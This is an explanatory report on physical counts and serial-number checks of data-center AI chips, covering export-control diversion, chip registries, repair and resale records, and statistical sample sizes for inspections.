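# Physical counts and serial-number checks of data-center AI chips

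## What a physical count of AI chips can and cannot show

In a physical count of AI chips, inspectors visit a data center and check its chips against a list of serial numbers. AI chips, also called accelerators, are built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is one example. Export-control officials count them to learn whether buyers have passed them on to places where US rules forbid them. Auditors and lenders count them because the chips are worth a lot of money and it is easy to add nonexistent chips to a spreadsheet. Researchers have also proposed counts as a way to check compliance with a future international agreement on AI.

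The method needs little new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten ways of checking on exported chips and rates on-site inspection among the most effective, but it is also the only one the paper labels "invasive" without qualification. Inspections that would catch a determined deceiver are harder to carry out. Brundage and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, place short-notice inspections and destructive testing of sample hardware in the top level of a four-level auditing scheme, and they judge the highest levels not yet feasible.

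### Four claims in one number

Suppose an operator tells a lender, or the US government, that it has 10,000 accelerators at a named site, in 1,250 servers of eight. The statement has four parts, and any of them can be false while the others are true:

- **Existence.** There are 10,000 chips, and not 9,000 chips and 10,000 lines in a file.
- **Genuineness.** The objects that carry the serial numbers are the working accelerators their labels name.
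- **Location.** The chips are at this address.
- **Completeness.** The list covers every accelerator at the site, and the operator has left none off it.

An inspector who opens a server and finds an empty slot cannot tell from that alone whether the missing chip never existed or is running in another country. The difference hardly matters to a lender, since the collateral is missing either way, but an export-control official's case depends on it. The seller's shipment record, which lists the serial numbers sent to each customer, can often settle whether the chip existed.

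Inspectors need a separate test of whether a chip is genuine, because a serial-number label can be attached to a fake. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas with serial-number labels for inspectors to find.

### Chips, modules, servers and racks

An inspector in the aisle of a data center sees only metal boxes, not chips, and has to know what is in them. The silicon, called a die, sits inside a package, and the package sits on a plug-in card or a module. That card or module is the smallest unit a technician would normally handle. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), both as a card and as a module on an eight-GPU board. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* describes eight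 modules of the later H200 sharing one baseboard inside the server.

The 10,000 accelerators in the example would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. One such server, NVIDIA's DGX H100, is 14 inches high, weighs up to 130 kilograms and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. At those figures, the 1,250 servers would weigh up to about 160 tonnes and could draw nearly 13 megawatts, not counting cooling. An inspector can use these totals as a rough test before opening any servers, since a building with a two-megawatt supply cannot run that many at anything like full load. Avellar and Grunewald similarly note that when inspectors lack a proper list, a violation is likely if a site should hold a very large number of chips but the building could not house them.

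Newer hardware comes in whole racks. NVIDIA's *Hardware* describes the DGX GB200 as linking 72 GPUs in a single rack. The rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and nine switch trays with none. Someone who counted all 27 trays and multiplied by four would report 108 GPUs instead of 72.

| Unit | Accelerators in it | Units needed for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Module or plug-in card | 1 | 10,000 |
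| GB200 compute tray | 4 | 2,500 |
| Eight-chip server | 8 | 1,250 |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 139 (the last one not quite full) |

Nvidia has changed what it counts as one GPU. Each of its Blackwell GPUs, the generation in the GB200, is a package containing two dies. In 2025 the company announced that it would count dies for the next generation, Rubin, so a rack with about the same amount of silicon would go from "NVL72" to "NVL144", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*. Nvidia later went back to counting packages, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Under the abandoned convention, an operator could have truthfully described 5,000 packages as 10,000 GPUs, so an inspector can test a claimed count only if it specifies the unit.

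An inspector also has to record the chips' models to tell whether a site is above or below a legal threshold, because these thresholds often come in units of computing capacity, which can't be counted directly. A US rule of November 2026 uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A draft AI treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, uses "H100-equivalents" and puts one H100 at a TPP of 15,824 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

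### From the list to the floor, and back

Inspectors can check the chips in a data center in two directions, as auditors do with goods in a warehouse. In a list-to-floor check, the inspector picks a serial number from the operator's asset register (its list of equipment and locations) and looks for the chip in the building. In a floor-to-list check, the inspector picks a chip in the building and looks for it on the register. According to McGraw Hill's *Willis & Adams International*, which is auditing teaching material, floor-to-list checks mainly test whether the list is complete and accurate, while list-to-floor checks test whether the listed goods exist. The auditing standard reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, in a version for accounting periods from 2010 to 2016, also describes test counts in both directions.

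The two checks catch opposite errors. If the register lists 10,000 accelerators and the building holds only 9,000 of them, about one in ten list-to-floor picks will lead to an empty slot, so enough picks will reveal the overstatement. Floor-to-list picks will all succeed, because every chip in the building is on the list. If the building instead holds all 10,000 listed chips plus 1,000 unlisted ones, every list-to-floor pick will succeed, however many the inspector makes. Only floor-to-list picks can reveal the hidden chips, and about one in eleven will land on one.

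Which direction of checking matters more depends on what the operator would gain by lying. A borrower gains by listing chips it does not have, as does a buyer that has shipped its servers on to China and needs them to seem present. The main check against both is to pick chips from the list and look for them in the data center. A government that wants more computing power than a treaty allows would instead leave chips off the list, and an inspector who only picked chips from its declaration would miss them.

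List-to-floor and floor-to-list checks both need a good list to be of much use. Avellar and Grunewald write that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips those are. A floor-to-list check is also limited to the rooms the inspector can enter.

### Who counts, and what they want to know

Most of the recent interest comes from export controls run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. In October 2022 BIS began to limit exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Sellers there offered the H800 instead of the H100, which has faster links between chips. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, and Lenovo Press marked the H800 as withdrawn in an update dated October 31. Buyers in many other countries could still get the restricted chips, which could then be resold. According to Avellar and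 Grunewald, a handful of large distributors supply a diffuse network of small resellers around the world, so a chip that left the United States lawfully can change hands several times. Whether anyone has broken the law then depends on where the chip is now, which can't be determined from the first sale's records. Moving controlled chips to a place or user that the rules do not allow is called diversion. BIS cited that risk in November 2026 when it added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have US headquarters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

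BIS mainly needs to know where the chips are, and its officials can visit a foreign buyer to check. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would require mechanisms to detect diversion of exported chips, and its text lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department could choose a different option, such as estimating a chip's location from how fast it answers distant servers. In mid-November 2026, negotiators were still working on the act as part of the annual defense bill.

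Chipmakers and server sellers want to know whether a customer still has what it bought. They are generally not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the goods, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. But BIS guidance requires them to ask questions when a deal raises red flags, and forbids them to deliberately avoid the answers. They also have their own shipment records, which gives them an advantage over anyone else counting the chips.

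Financial auditors care about existence and condition. When inventory is material to a company's accounts, the standard in Chartered Accountants Ireland's collection requires them to gather evidence on both and to attend the count unless that is impracticable. A chip's exact location matters to them mostly because it helps them find the chip. A lender who has taken chips as security has more at stake in the same facts. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the site in the example would hold some $310 million of chips. The lender also needs to know that the borrower owns the chips and has not pledged them to someone else, which a serial number cannot show.

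Inspectors under an AI agreement do not exist yet. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with the location, type and quantity of its chips and serial numbers where available, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until the agreement's technical body had arranged to certify their destruction, so a government could not explain missing chips simply by saying they had broken. These inspectors would care far more than a lender does about whether the register lists every chip. Yet for declared data centers, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sketches a list-to-floor check, in which inspectors look for a random sample of the expected chips. To find chips missing from the declarations, it relies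 mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward.

### Remote users, workloads and undeclared sites

Even if a count found all 10,000 accelerators at the example site present and genuine, with none left off the list, it would not show who uses them. Customers rent the computing power over the internet. BIS (2026) said it released its November rule because remote arrangements through third countries could get around the existing restrictions. The rule requires a license to supply chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data center giving companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. An operator could rent out that much with less than 8 percent of the example site, and an inspector there would see nothing unusual. Evidence of who uses the chips is in customer contracts and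 in the records of who received which machines. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of those records as a separate mechanism, which no export-control regime yet uses.

A physical count does not show what the chips computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using devices that sample the traffic between servers, and sensors that log power draw, to check whether the work an operator declares matches what its machines did. The count still matters because it determines the total chip-hours available. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Ten thousand chips running for a 30-day month supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the true number of chips is 11,000, the operator has another 720,000 chip-hours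 a month that do not appear in the accounts, even if the rest of the bookkeeping is accurate.

The most serious limit of a physical count is that it misses sites nobody declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities, learned this in Iraq. Its early approach relied heavily on routine inspection of facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald count among the reasons it missed the country's secret weapons program. For AI chips, larger sites are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They say it is unclear how easily sites with 1,000 chips could be found, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By that estimate, someone would probably notice the example site even if its owner did not declare it, but might miss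 the same chips split among ten buildings of 1,000 each.

A physical count can help reveal hidden sites only when inspectors compare it with records of how many chips the operator acquired. If shipment records show that an operator bought 12,000 accelerators and inspectors find 10,000 at its only declared site, 2,000 are unaccounted for. They may be in a warehouse, a scrapyard or another country, and more counting at the declared site will not find them.

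## Assembling the list of serial numbers that should be there

An operator writes its own asset register, so it can list chips that don't exist and make up serial numbers for them. The inspector therefore needs a second list, drawn from the records of the companies that built, sold and repaired the equipment. These companies may record different numbers for the same chip, and some may record only how many chips they shipped.

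### Numbers on the chip, the server and the rack

Nvidia gives each board a serial number and prints it on a bar-code sticker. On an H100 card the sticker is near the metal bracket, but its position varies by model (NVIDIA, 2023). The board also stores the number electronically, and a technician can read it with nvidia-smi, a command-line tool for managing Nvidia's GPUs. According to the tool's manual, the stored number matches the printed one, so an inspector can compare the two to check whether a label belongs to the board it is on.

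The tool also reports a UUID (universally unique identifier), which belongs to the GPU and does not appear on any label. The UUID is a safer basis for the list than the board serial number, which several GPUs on one board may share, according to the manual. Removing repeated board serial numbers as duplicates would then undercount the chips. In the sample readouts in NVIDIA's guide, an eight-GPU baseboard and one of the GPU modules have the same serial number, though this may only be a placeholder. Part numbers can't be used to tell chips apart, since every unit of a model can have the same one.

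| Identifier | What it belongs to | How to read it | Who is likely to have it on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board serial number | Card or module | Label, bar code or software | Chipmaker, server builder, operator |
| UUID | GPU | Software only | Operator |
| Server serial number | Server | Label or management software | Server builder, distributor, reseller, operator |
| Rack serial number or label | Rack | Label; software on some newer systems | Rack assembler, operator |

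Reading 10,000 labels by eye would take a long time. Dell tells technicians to reach the GPUs in one of its eight-GPU servers by powering the machine off, removing the fan cage, undoing ten screws and pulling out the GPU tray. Operators can instead collect the numbers by software, using either nvidia-smi or the server's management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the main operating system is off. Some servers have no such controller, according to NVIDIA's guide, and some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers. The operator can edit the resulting file either way, so an inspector who doubts it needs attestation, in which the chip proves its identity with a secret key.

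The next step is to match each chip to a server, as repair staff already do. Dell's *How to identify a failed NVIDIA GPU (Slot) with Nvidia-SMI* describes a customer sending the nvidia-smi output for a faulty GPU to support staff, who find its slot by looking up its serial number in the server's own hardware report. On systems built from trays, nvidia-smi can report the position itself, giving the chassis serial number, a slot number that counts the switch trays and a tray index that skips them. An inspector has to know whether the operator's floor map uses the slot number or the tray index, or chips will seem to be in the wrong trays.

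The server's serial number links the chip to a shipment if the seller put that number on the packing list or invoice. A complete entry for one accelerator would include its board serial number and UUID, its position in the server, the server's serial number, the rack, and the shipment it arrived in. The example site needs 10,000 such entries, but only 1,250 servers have to be matched to shipments.

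### Where serial numbers drop out of the sales records

Chips reach operators by several routes, which Avellar and Grunewald map for Nvidia. Some customers buy from Nvidia itself and others from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Others buy from a reseller, which gets its stock from a distributor such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro or Arrow Electronics. On the longest route, four companies handle a chip before the operator does:

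1. Nvidia ships modules to a server builder. Its record can list every module's serial number, but the customer it names is the server builder.
2. The server builder puts eight modules in a server and gives the server a serial number of its own. If it writes down which modules went into which server, that record connects the two sets of numbers.
3. The distributor and the reseller handle boxed servers and have no need to open them. Their paperwork can identify the servers by serial number, or it can simply say "40 servers".
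4. The operator unpacks the servers, switches them on and can read every number again.

Module serial numbers can disappear from the paperwork when the server builder assembles the server, and server serial numbers when a reseller lists only quantities on its invoices. An inspector who asks Nvidia where a given H100 went may learn only that it went to Super Micro. To trace it further, the inspector has to get records from each later seller, perhaps in several countries.

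Shipping papers may not supply the missing serial numbers. A bill of lading or air waybill describes a shipment's contents and names the parties, and warehouse records confirm that the quantities match the manifest. A shipment of 40 servers can match its papers at every stop without anyone comparing a serial number.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors pick chips at random and trace each one through these documents, from the manufacturer to the final building. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and companies can hide behind obscure ownership structures. They think it would be most practical for checking that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. Once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them requires access to that company's records, which may be impractical without formal agreements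 between governments.

Support contracts can sometimes provide a shortcut. Under Nvidia's support terms, entitlements identify the customer's account, the product and, "when applicable", the serial number. Customers have to tell Nvidia when they move covered equipment, partly because it needs the right address to deliver spare parts by the next business day. Nvidia may therefore know a server's current address even if it sold the server through three other companies. But these records depend on customers reporting moves, and a company that had sent its servers to China would have good reason to leave the old address in place.

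### What export licenses and filings record

US export records are better evidence of how many chips went to whom than of which individual chips were shipped. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically in a government system, which issues a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can see the filing, but the public cannot. If the export needs a license, auditors can check the parties, quantities and destinations in the paperwork against the license.

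Avellar and Grunewald list quantities and end users, but not serial numbers, among the information BIS holds from license applications and export filings. The quantities are not a current inventory, because they add up what was shipped without subtracting what the customer later returned, moved or sold. General US recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs, although data centers with a special BIS approval must keep them. The filings also contain only what exporters declare, and prosecutors have alleged false customs declarations in some smuggling cases.

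A BIS official visiting the example site may therefore know that the buyer received about 10,000 accelerators but have no list of serial numbers to pick from. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company supply a list before the visit, along with its export license, a rack map, and the shipping and receiving logs. The official should also get the seller's list. A computer can then compare the two lists in full, which takes far less work than opening even a few servers.

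Serial numbers only on the seller's list belong to chips that the operator may have returned, moved or sold. Numbers only on the operator's list may be typing errors, may belong to chips bought from someone else, or may be made up. Even if the lists match, the chips may not be there, because an operator that has sold its servers can keep the paperwork that came with them.

### From 10,285 shipped to 10,000 expected

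Suppose the shipment records for the example site show 10,285 accelerators, while the operator says it has 10,000. The difference of 285 may have an innocent explanation. The operator first received 1,280 servers of eight, or 10,240 accelerators. Over the following year, 45 accelerators failed and the seller sent 45 replacements. The operator also moved 30 servers, or 240 accelerators, to another site with the required permission.

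| Event | Change | Expected at the site | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delivery, 1,280 servers | +10,240 | 10,240 | Seller's shipment record |
| Replacement modules arrive | +45 | 10,285 | Seller's repair shipments |
| Failed modules go back | −45 | 10,240 | Seller's receipt for each return |
| 30 servers move to another site | −240 | 10,000 | Permission, transport papers, the other site's register |

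An inspector who is missing one of these records can easily get the expected count wrong by 45. Many companies keep warranty shipments in a different system from sales. An inspector who has the sales record but not the warranty shipments starts from 10,240, subtracts the 45 returns and the 240 moved chips, and expects 9,955, so the site seems to have 45 chips too many. If the inspector has both shipment records but no list of returns, the expected number is 10,045 and the site seems to be 45 short.

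The inspector also has to make the same changes to the serial numbers on the list. If all 45 failures were in servers that stayed, the correct list has 9,955 original numbers and 45 new ones. An operator that never updated its register would still report 10,000 chips, and a plain count would match. But the register would list 45 chips that had gone back to the seller and omit 45 that were in the building.

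The seller should confirm each return, because an operator that had sold 45 chips could claim that they had failed. Nvidia's return procedure can provide useful evidence, since its support terms require a support engineer to confirm that a replacement is needed before the process starts. Nvidia's 2023 *RMA Process* (return merchandise authorization) also asks for a system log that includes nvidia-smi data. A chip may be too broken to produce that log, but the seller can still read its label when it arrives.

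The inspector and the operator should fix a date for the list and record anything in transit on that date, so that they don't mistake units awaiting return for unexplained extras. In one version of Nvidia's service, the replacement arrives first and the customer has ten days to send the failed unit back. A site with 10,000 accelerators on its list could therefore legitimately have 10,003 on the day of a visit, with three in boxes waiting for a courier.

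The 240 moved chips deserve more attention than the 45 returned ones because they make up most of the difference and no seller has received them back. A letter of permission shows that the operator was allowed to move 30 servers, but not that the servers arrived. The inspector can check whether their serial numbers appear on the other site's register and include some of them in a count there.

### Why repairs change the list, and how often

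The serial number belongs to the board, so replacing the board changes the number. The number of serial numbers that change in one repair depends on the hardware. Dell's instructions for an H100 server have the technician replace only the failed GPU, which changes one number. For the A100, an older Nvidia chip, Dell describes a replacement baseboard that comes with eight new GPUs attached and tells technicians not to remove any of them. If the example site used that hardware and 45 chips failed on 45 different baseboards, replacing those baseboards would change 360 serial numbers.

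Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year, from a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At that rate, an operator with 10,240 accelerators would replace about 46 a year, close to the 45 in the example. The rate is much less certain than it looks, because it is based on only six replacements. The study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), gives no yearly rate. It reports that the center replaced four A100s in 895 days because they would not start, and two H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. Dividing those six replacements by the total running time of about 11.7 million GPU-hours, or some 1,340 GPU-years, gives the yearly rate.

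Six failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the failures were independent of one another, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.16 to 0.97 percent a year, which means 17 to 100 replacements at the example site. The A100s failed at about 0.36 percent a year and the H100s at about 0.8 percent, but the H100 figure is based on only two failed chips. The H100s were also new and lightly used, with an average utilization of about 20 percent, so a busy commercial site might wear its chips out faster.

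Other evidence does not settle how often GPUs are replaced. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports one GPU replacement in a year among 128 of Nvidia's much older V100s, or about 0.8 percent. The same cluster also lost five ordinary processors and two network cards, so its overall hardware failure rate of 6.25 percent would greatly overstate how often GPU serial numbers change. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing vendor repair. Those rates are far higher than 0.45 percent a year, but they cover hardware in general, and replacing a part such as a power supply does not change GPU serial numbers.

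An inspector should not reject a claim of 90 replacements just because a study predicts 46. A claim of 1,000 would be a good reason to ask questions, but even then the seller's return records are much better evidence than any average.

### Second-hand chips

When an operator buys used accelerators, the chipmaker's shipment records still list the first buyer, even though the serial numbers are genuine and the chips may be where the new owner says they are. Support records may not help either, because NVIDIA does not let customers transfer support entitlements and may end them when the product changes hands. An inspector then has to rely on sales contracts and payments between the two owners, and on the first owner's confirmation that it removed the chips from its register.

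US export rules still apply to chips after they are resold. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign resellers are liable too, under the principle that "the law follows the goods". However, a small reseller that has closed may leave no records. An inspector can still confirm that the chips are genuine and present, but may not be able to determine how they got there.

### The same serial number on two lists

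Two customers may list the same serial number, though only one of them can have it. The cause will often be ordinary, such as a copying error or a seller that forgot to delete the chip from its register after a sale. A more serious possibility is serial-number swapping, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as moving the identifier from one chip to another. The second chip then passes a label check, while the first may be somewhere it should not be.

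An inspector with only one customer's list cannot detect a duplicate serial number, because the number appears only once on that list. The seller can spot the duplicate if both customers register for support or ask for repairs. To find out which customer has the chip, inspectors can ask both to produce it on the same day, compare the UUIDs, and read the serial number electronically as well as from the label, because moving a sticker does not change what the board reports. If both boards still report the same number, the inspectors need attestation to tell them apart.

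### Chips designed by their own operator

Google designs AI chips called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium chips. When such a company installs its own chips in its own data centers, no outside seller has a shipment record. The company wrote both the list of chips that should exist and the list of where they are, so comparing the two can catch mistakes but is weak evidence that the company didn't deliberately leave chips out. The research group Convergence Analysis noted in 2024 that most chip designers other than Nvidia and AMD kept their chips and sold cloud access to them.

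The nearest outside records are those of the factories that make and package the silicon. BIS already requires chip factories to file quarterly reports on certain design companies that use them, though Avellar and Grunewald describe these as reports on who the customers are. Production figures would also need adjusting, because some dies fail testing and never become accelerators. The figures could still set an upper limit on the number of chips. If a factory delivered enough good dies for 50,000 accelerators and the operator declares 30,000, an inspector can ask about the other 20,000.

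### A central registry

Many of these problems exist because each company has only its own part of a chip's history. Several researchers have proposed that a government agency keep the whole history in one place. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS set up a registry of serial numbers and owners, from which it could pick chips at random to check. Grunewald and Tim Fist had earlier called on BIS to consider collecting much more detail on the location and ownership of controlled chips, possibly through a new notification requirement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (2024) asked for a narrower registry of large groups of advanced chips inside the United States. BIS could use it to locate big clusters, but not to follow a single chip from one owner to the next.

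Convergence Analysis describes a registry in which manufacturers would record the chips they make and owners would report each transfer. An inspector could then look up the example site and get a list of the 10,000 serial numbers that should be there on a given date. Its history would already include the 45 replacements and the 240 moved chips, and it could flag a serial number as soon as a second company claimed it. The registry would include chips that Google or Amazon makes for itself only if the rule covered production as well as sales.

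Registering new chips looks fairly easy. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips when Convergence Analysis wrote, so the government would need the cooperation of only two or three companies, which already issue serial numbers.

Reporting transfers is much harder, because many are between two foreign companies. US arms rules require American organizations to report some transfers, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring this when both parties are foreign. It suggests expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad, and threatening to cut off companies that do not report. It also expects substantial objections from allies worried about American power and surveillance. Avellar and Grunewald likewise doubt that every country would cooperate in tracking re-exports. Without that cooperation,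 the registry would be weakest on resales abroad, where export-control officials most need it.

Funding is another obstacle. Convergence Analysis thought that a president could order BIS to create a registry but could not fund it without Congress. The Trump administration has since requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. Storing the serial numbers would probably cost less than paying staff to chase missing reports and investigate conflicting entries. Without that work, the registry would gradually fill with outdated addresses.

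Companies and governments would also worry about secrecy, because a complete registry, if leaked, would show competitors, thieves and foreign militaries how much computing power each company has and where it is. The US government already keeps export filings confidential for commercial and national-security reasons, and a registry with current locations would be more sensitive. BIS could limit the risk by giving an inspector only the entries for the site under inspection, although the agency would still hold the full registry.

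A registry would not remove the need for physical counts, since an owner can report a false location to BIS as easily as to a lender. It would also start with a large gap, because companies have already sold so many chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would try to find existing chips through supply-chain records and mandatory reports, backed by intelligence work, power-use monitoring and whistleblowers, which is much more work than recording a serial number at the factory. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international body that would keep a chip register, points out that it is easy to remove chips from a register later but much harder to track down ones that were left off. That favors starting with a broad definition of which chips to include, even if some of them never need inspection.

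## Deciding how many chips to check

An inspector with a list of 10,000 serial numbers could look for every one, but on servers like the Dell machine described earlier, that would mean 1,250 shutdowns. A random sample takes far less work, and the inspector can calculate how likely it is to miss a problem. The inspector first has to decide how small a shortfall the sample should catch and how much risk of missing it is acceptable.

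### The chance of finding a missing chip

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 listed chips are missing. The first random pick has 9,900 chances in 10,000 of landing on a chip that is there. If it does, the second has 9,899 chances in 9,999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that every sampled chip turns up, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one missing chip. With N chips on the list, D of them missing and n in the sample, that chance is:

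1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If 100 out of 10,000 chips are missing, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them first passes 95 percent at 294 checks.

This formula is awkward to solve for n, so nuclear inspectors use a shortcut. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks samples of the containers that a nuclear plant declares, and its safeguards glossary gives the sample size as:

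n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

β is the accepted chance of missing the problem, so it is 0.05 for 95 percent detection. To see where this comes from, consider one missing chip. It has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and 1 − n/N of staying out. The inspector misses the shortfall only if all D missing chips stay out, which has a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the shortcut. It slightly overstates the work, because each missing chip that stays out of the sample makes the next one a little more likely to be in it.

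For the 1 percent shortfall, the shortcut gives 296 checks, two more than necessary. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the agency's formula gives at most three more checks than the exact calculation in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards. The agency's statistics manual, IAEA (1982), also has a more accurate version, which replaces N with N − (D − 1)/2 and gives 294. In one of the manual's examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium, and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting that 1,500 kilograms are missing. A thief would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, and the inspectors need to check 470 containers.

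### Why the shortfall matters more than the fleet

A site with ten times as many chips needs hardly any more checks to catch the same percentage shortfall:

| Share of listed chips missing | Checks for 95% detection, 10,000 chips | Checks for 95% detection, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 59 |
| 1% | 294 | 298 |
| 0.5% | 581 | 596 |
| 0.1% | 2,588 | 2,950 |

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, each check has about a 1 percent chance of finding a missing chip, whatever the size of the fleet. Even in an infinitely large fleet, an inspector would need only 299 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The size of the shortfall matters much more than the size of the fleet. If only 10 of 10,000 chips are missing, the inspector needs about 2,590 checks for the same chance, and if only one is missing, 9,500.

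Fleet size matters when the inspector wants to detect a fixed number of missing chips rather than a percentage. Detecting that 100 chips are missing takes 294 checks in a fleet of 10,000 and 2,950 in a fleet of 100,000. Export controls and treaties are usually concerned with a fixed number, because 100 smuggled chips can provide the same computing power regardless of the size of the fleet they came from.

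The inspector therefore has to decide how many missing chips would be serious. At the example site, catching a loss of about 760 H100s, the threshold in the US rule of November 2026, would take 38 checks. Catching a loss of 16, the limit for unregistered clusters in the draft treaty described earlier, would take about 1,700.

The accepted risk of missing a shortfall affects the number of checks less. The IAEA commonly plans for detection chances of 20, 50 or 90 percent, which it calls low, medium and high. For a 1 percent shortfall at the example site, those levels require 23, 69 and 227 checks, and 99 percent would require 448. A 20 percent chance of detection may deter an operator that would lose all future chip supplies if caught, but it gives little assurance to a lender relying on a single count.

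### When whole servers are missing

These sample sizes assume that the inspector picks chips one at a time from the whole list. Reading all eight chips in each opened server can badly weaken the sample. Suppose 13 whole servers, or 104 chips, are missing from the example site. An inspector who picks 37 servers at random and reads every chip in them checks 296 chips, which would be enough to catch a 1 percent shortfall if they were picked individually. Because they were picked by server, the chance of finding the shortfall is only about 32 percent.

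Checking all eight chips in a server gives little more information than checking one, because they are either all there or all gone. The calculation should therefore use servers, with 13 missing out of 1,250 and 37 in the sample. If the inspector had drawn the 296 chips individually, they would have been spread over about 267 servers, and the chance of finding at least one missing chip would have been about 96 percent. Checking every chip in fewer servers is attractive because opening 37 servers is much less work than opening 267.

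A good rule is to sample the unit most likely to disappear as a whole. Sellers deliver chips in servers, so diverted chips may well leave in servers too. To have a 95 percent chance of catching 13 missing servers, the inspector has to check 257 of them, and one chip in each is enough. The sample size is quite different if someone has removed individual modules and left the servers in place:

| How 104 missing chips left the site | Servers affected | Servers to open for 95% detection, reading all eight slots |
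|---|---|---|
| One from each server | 104 | 35 |
| Two from each server | 52 | 69 |
| Four from each server | 26 | 135 |
| All eight from each server | 13 | 257 |

The inspector can avoid some of this work by counting all 1,250 servers from the aisle and opening only a sample. The full count reveals any missing server that has left a gap in a rack, and opening the sample can reveal empty slots inside the servers that remain. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald similarly suggests that private auditors check that the number of servers matches expectations and then inspect a few closely. Counting is even easier with newer hardware, since the example site would need only 139 racks.

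A full count from the aisle does not help if the missing servers have been replaced by empty cases or dummies, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. The inspector must then again test 257 servers to find 13 bad ones. The IAEA has a similar problem with fuel assemblies stored in baskets, and uses two-stage plans that set one sample size for the containers and another for the items inside. Plant-health inspectors also face it when pests gather in a few parts of a shipment. *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), treats clustered pests separately from evenly spread ones.

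### Tests that miss some fakes

The calculation so far assumes that the inspector recognizes every problem in the sample. That is reasonable for an empty slot, but an inspector may mistake a fake chip for a real one. The IAEA therefore separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective, and the chance of detection depends on both. If an inspector recognizes a fake half the time and 1 percent of the chips at a site are fake, each check has only a 0.5 percent chance of exposing one, so a 95 percent chance of detection requires about 600 checks. As a rough rule, the inspector divides the sample size calculated for perfect recognition by the chance of recognizing a fake.

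The rule breaks down when there are very few fakes to find. With four fakes and a test that catches each one half the time, testing all 10,000 chips once would still find nothing in one case out of sixteen. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) shows the same effect in a search for secret groups of chips hidden at other businesses' sites. It calculates how many visits a year inspectors need for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group within two years:

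| Hidden groups used for a training run of 10^26 operations | Visits a year if a visit always finds the chips | If it finds them 75% of the time | If it finds them 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips each | 2,649 | 3,532 | 5,297 |
| 2,048 chips each | 329 | 785 | 1,525 |

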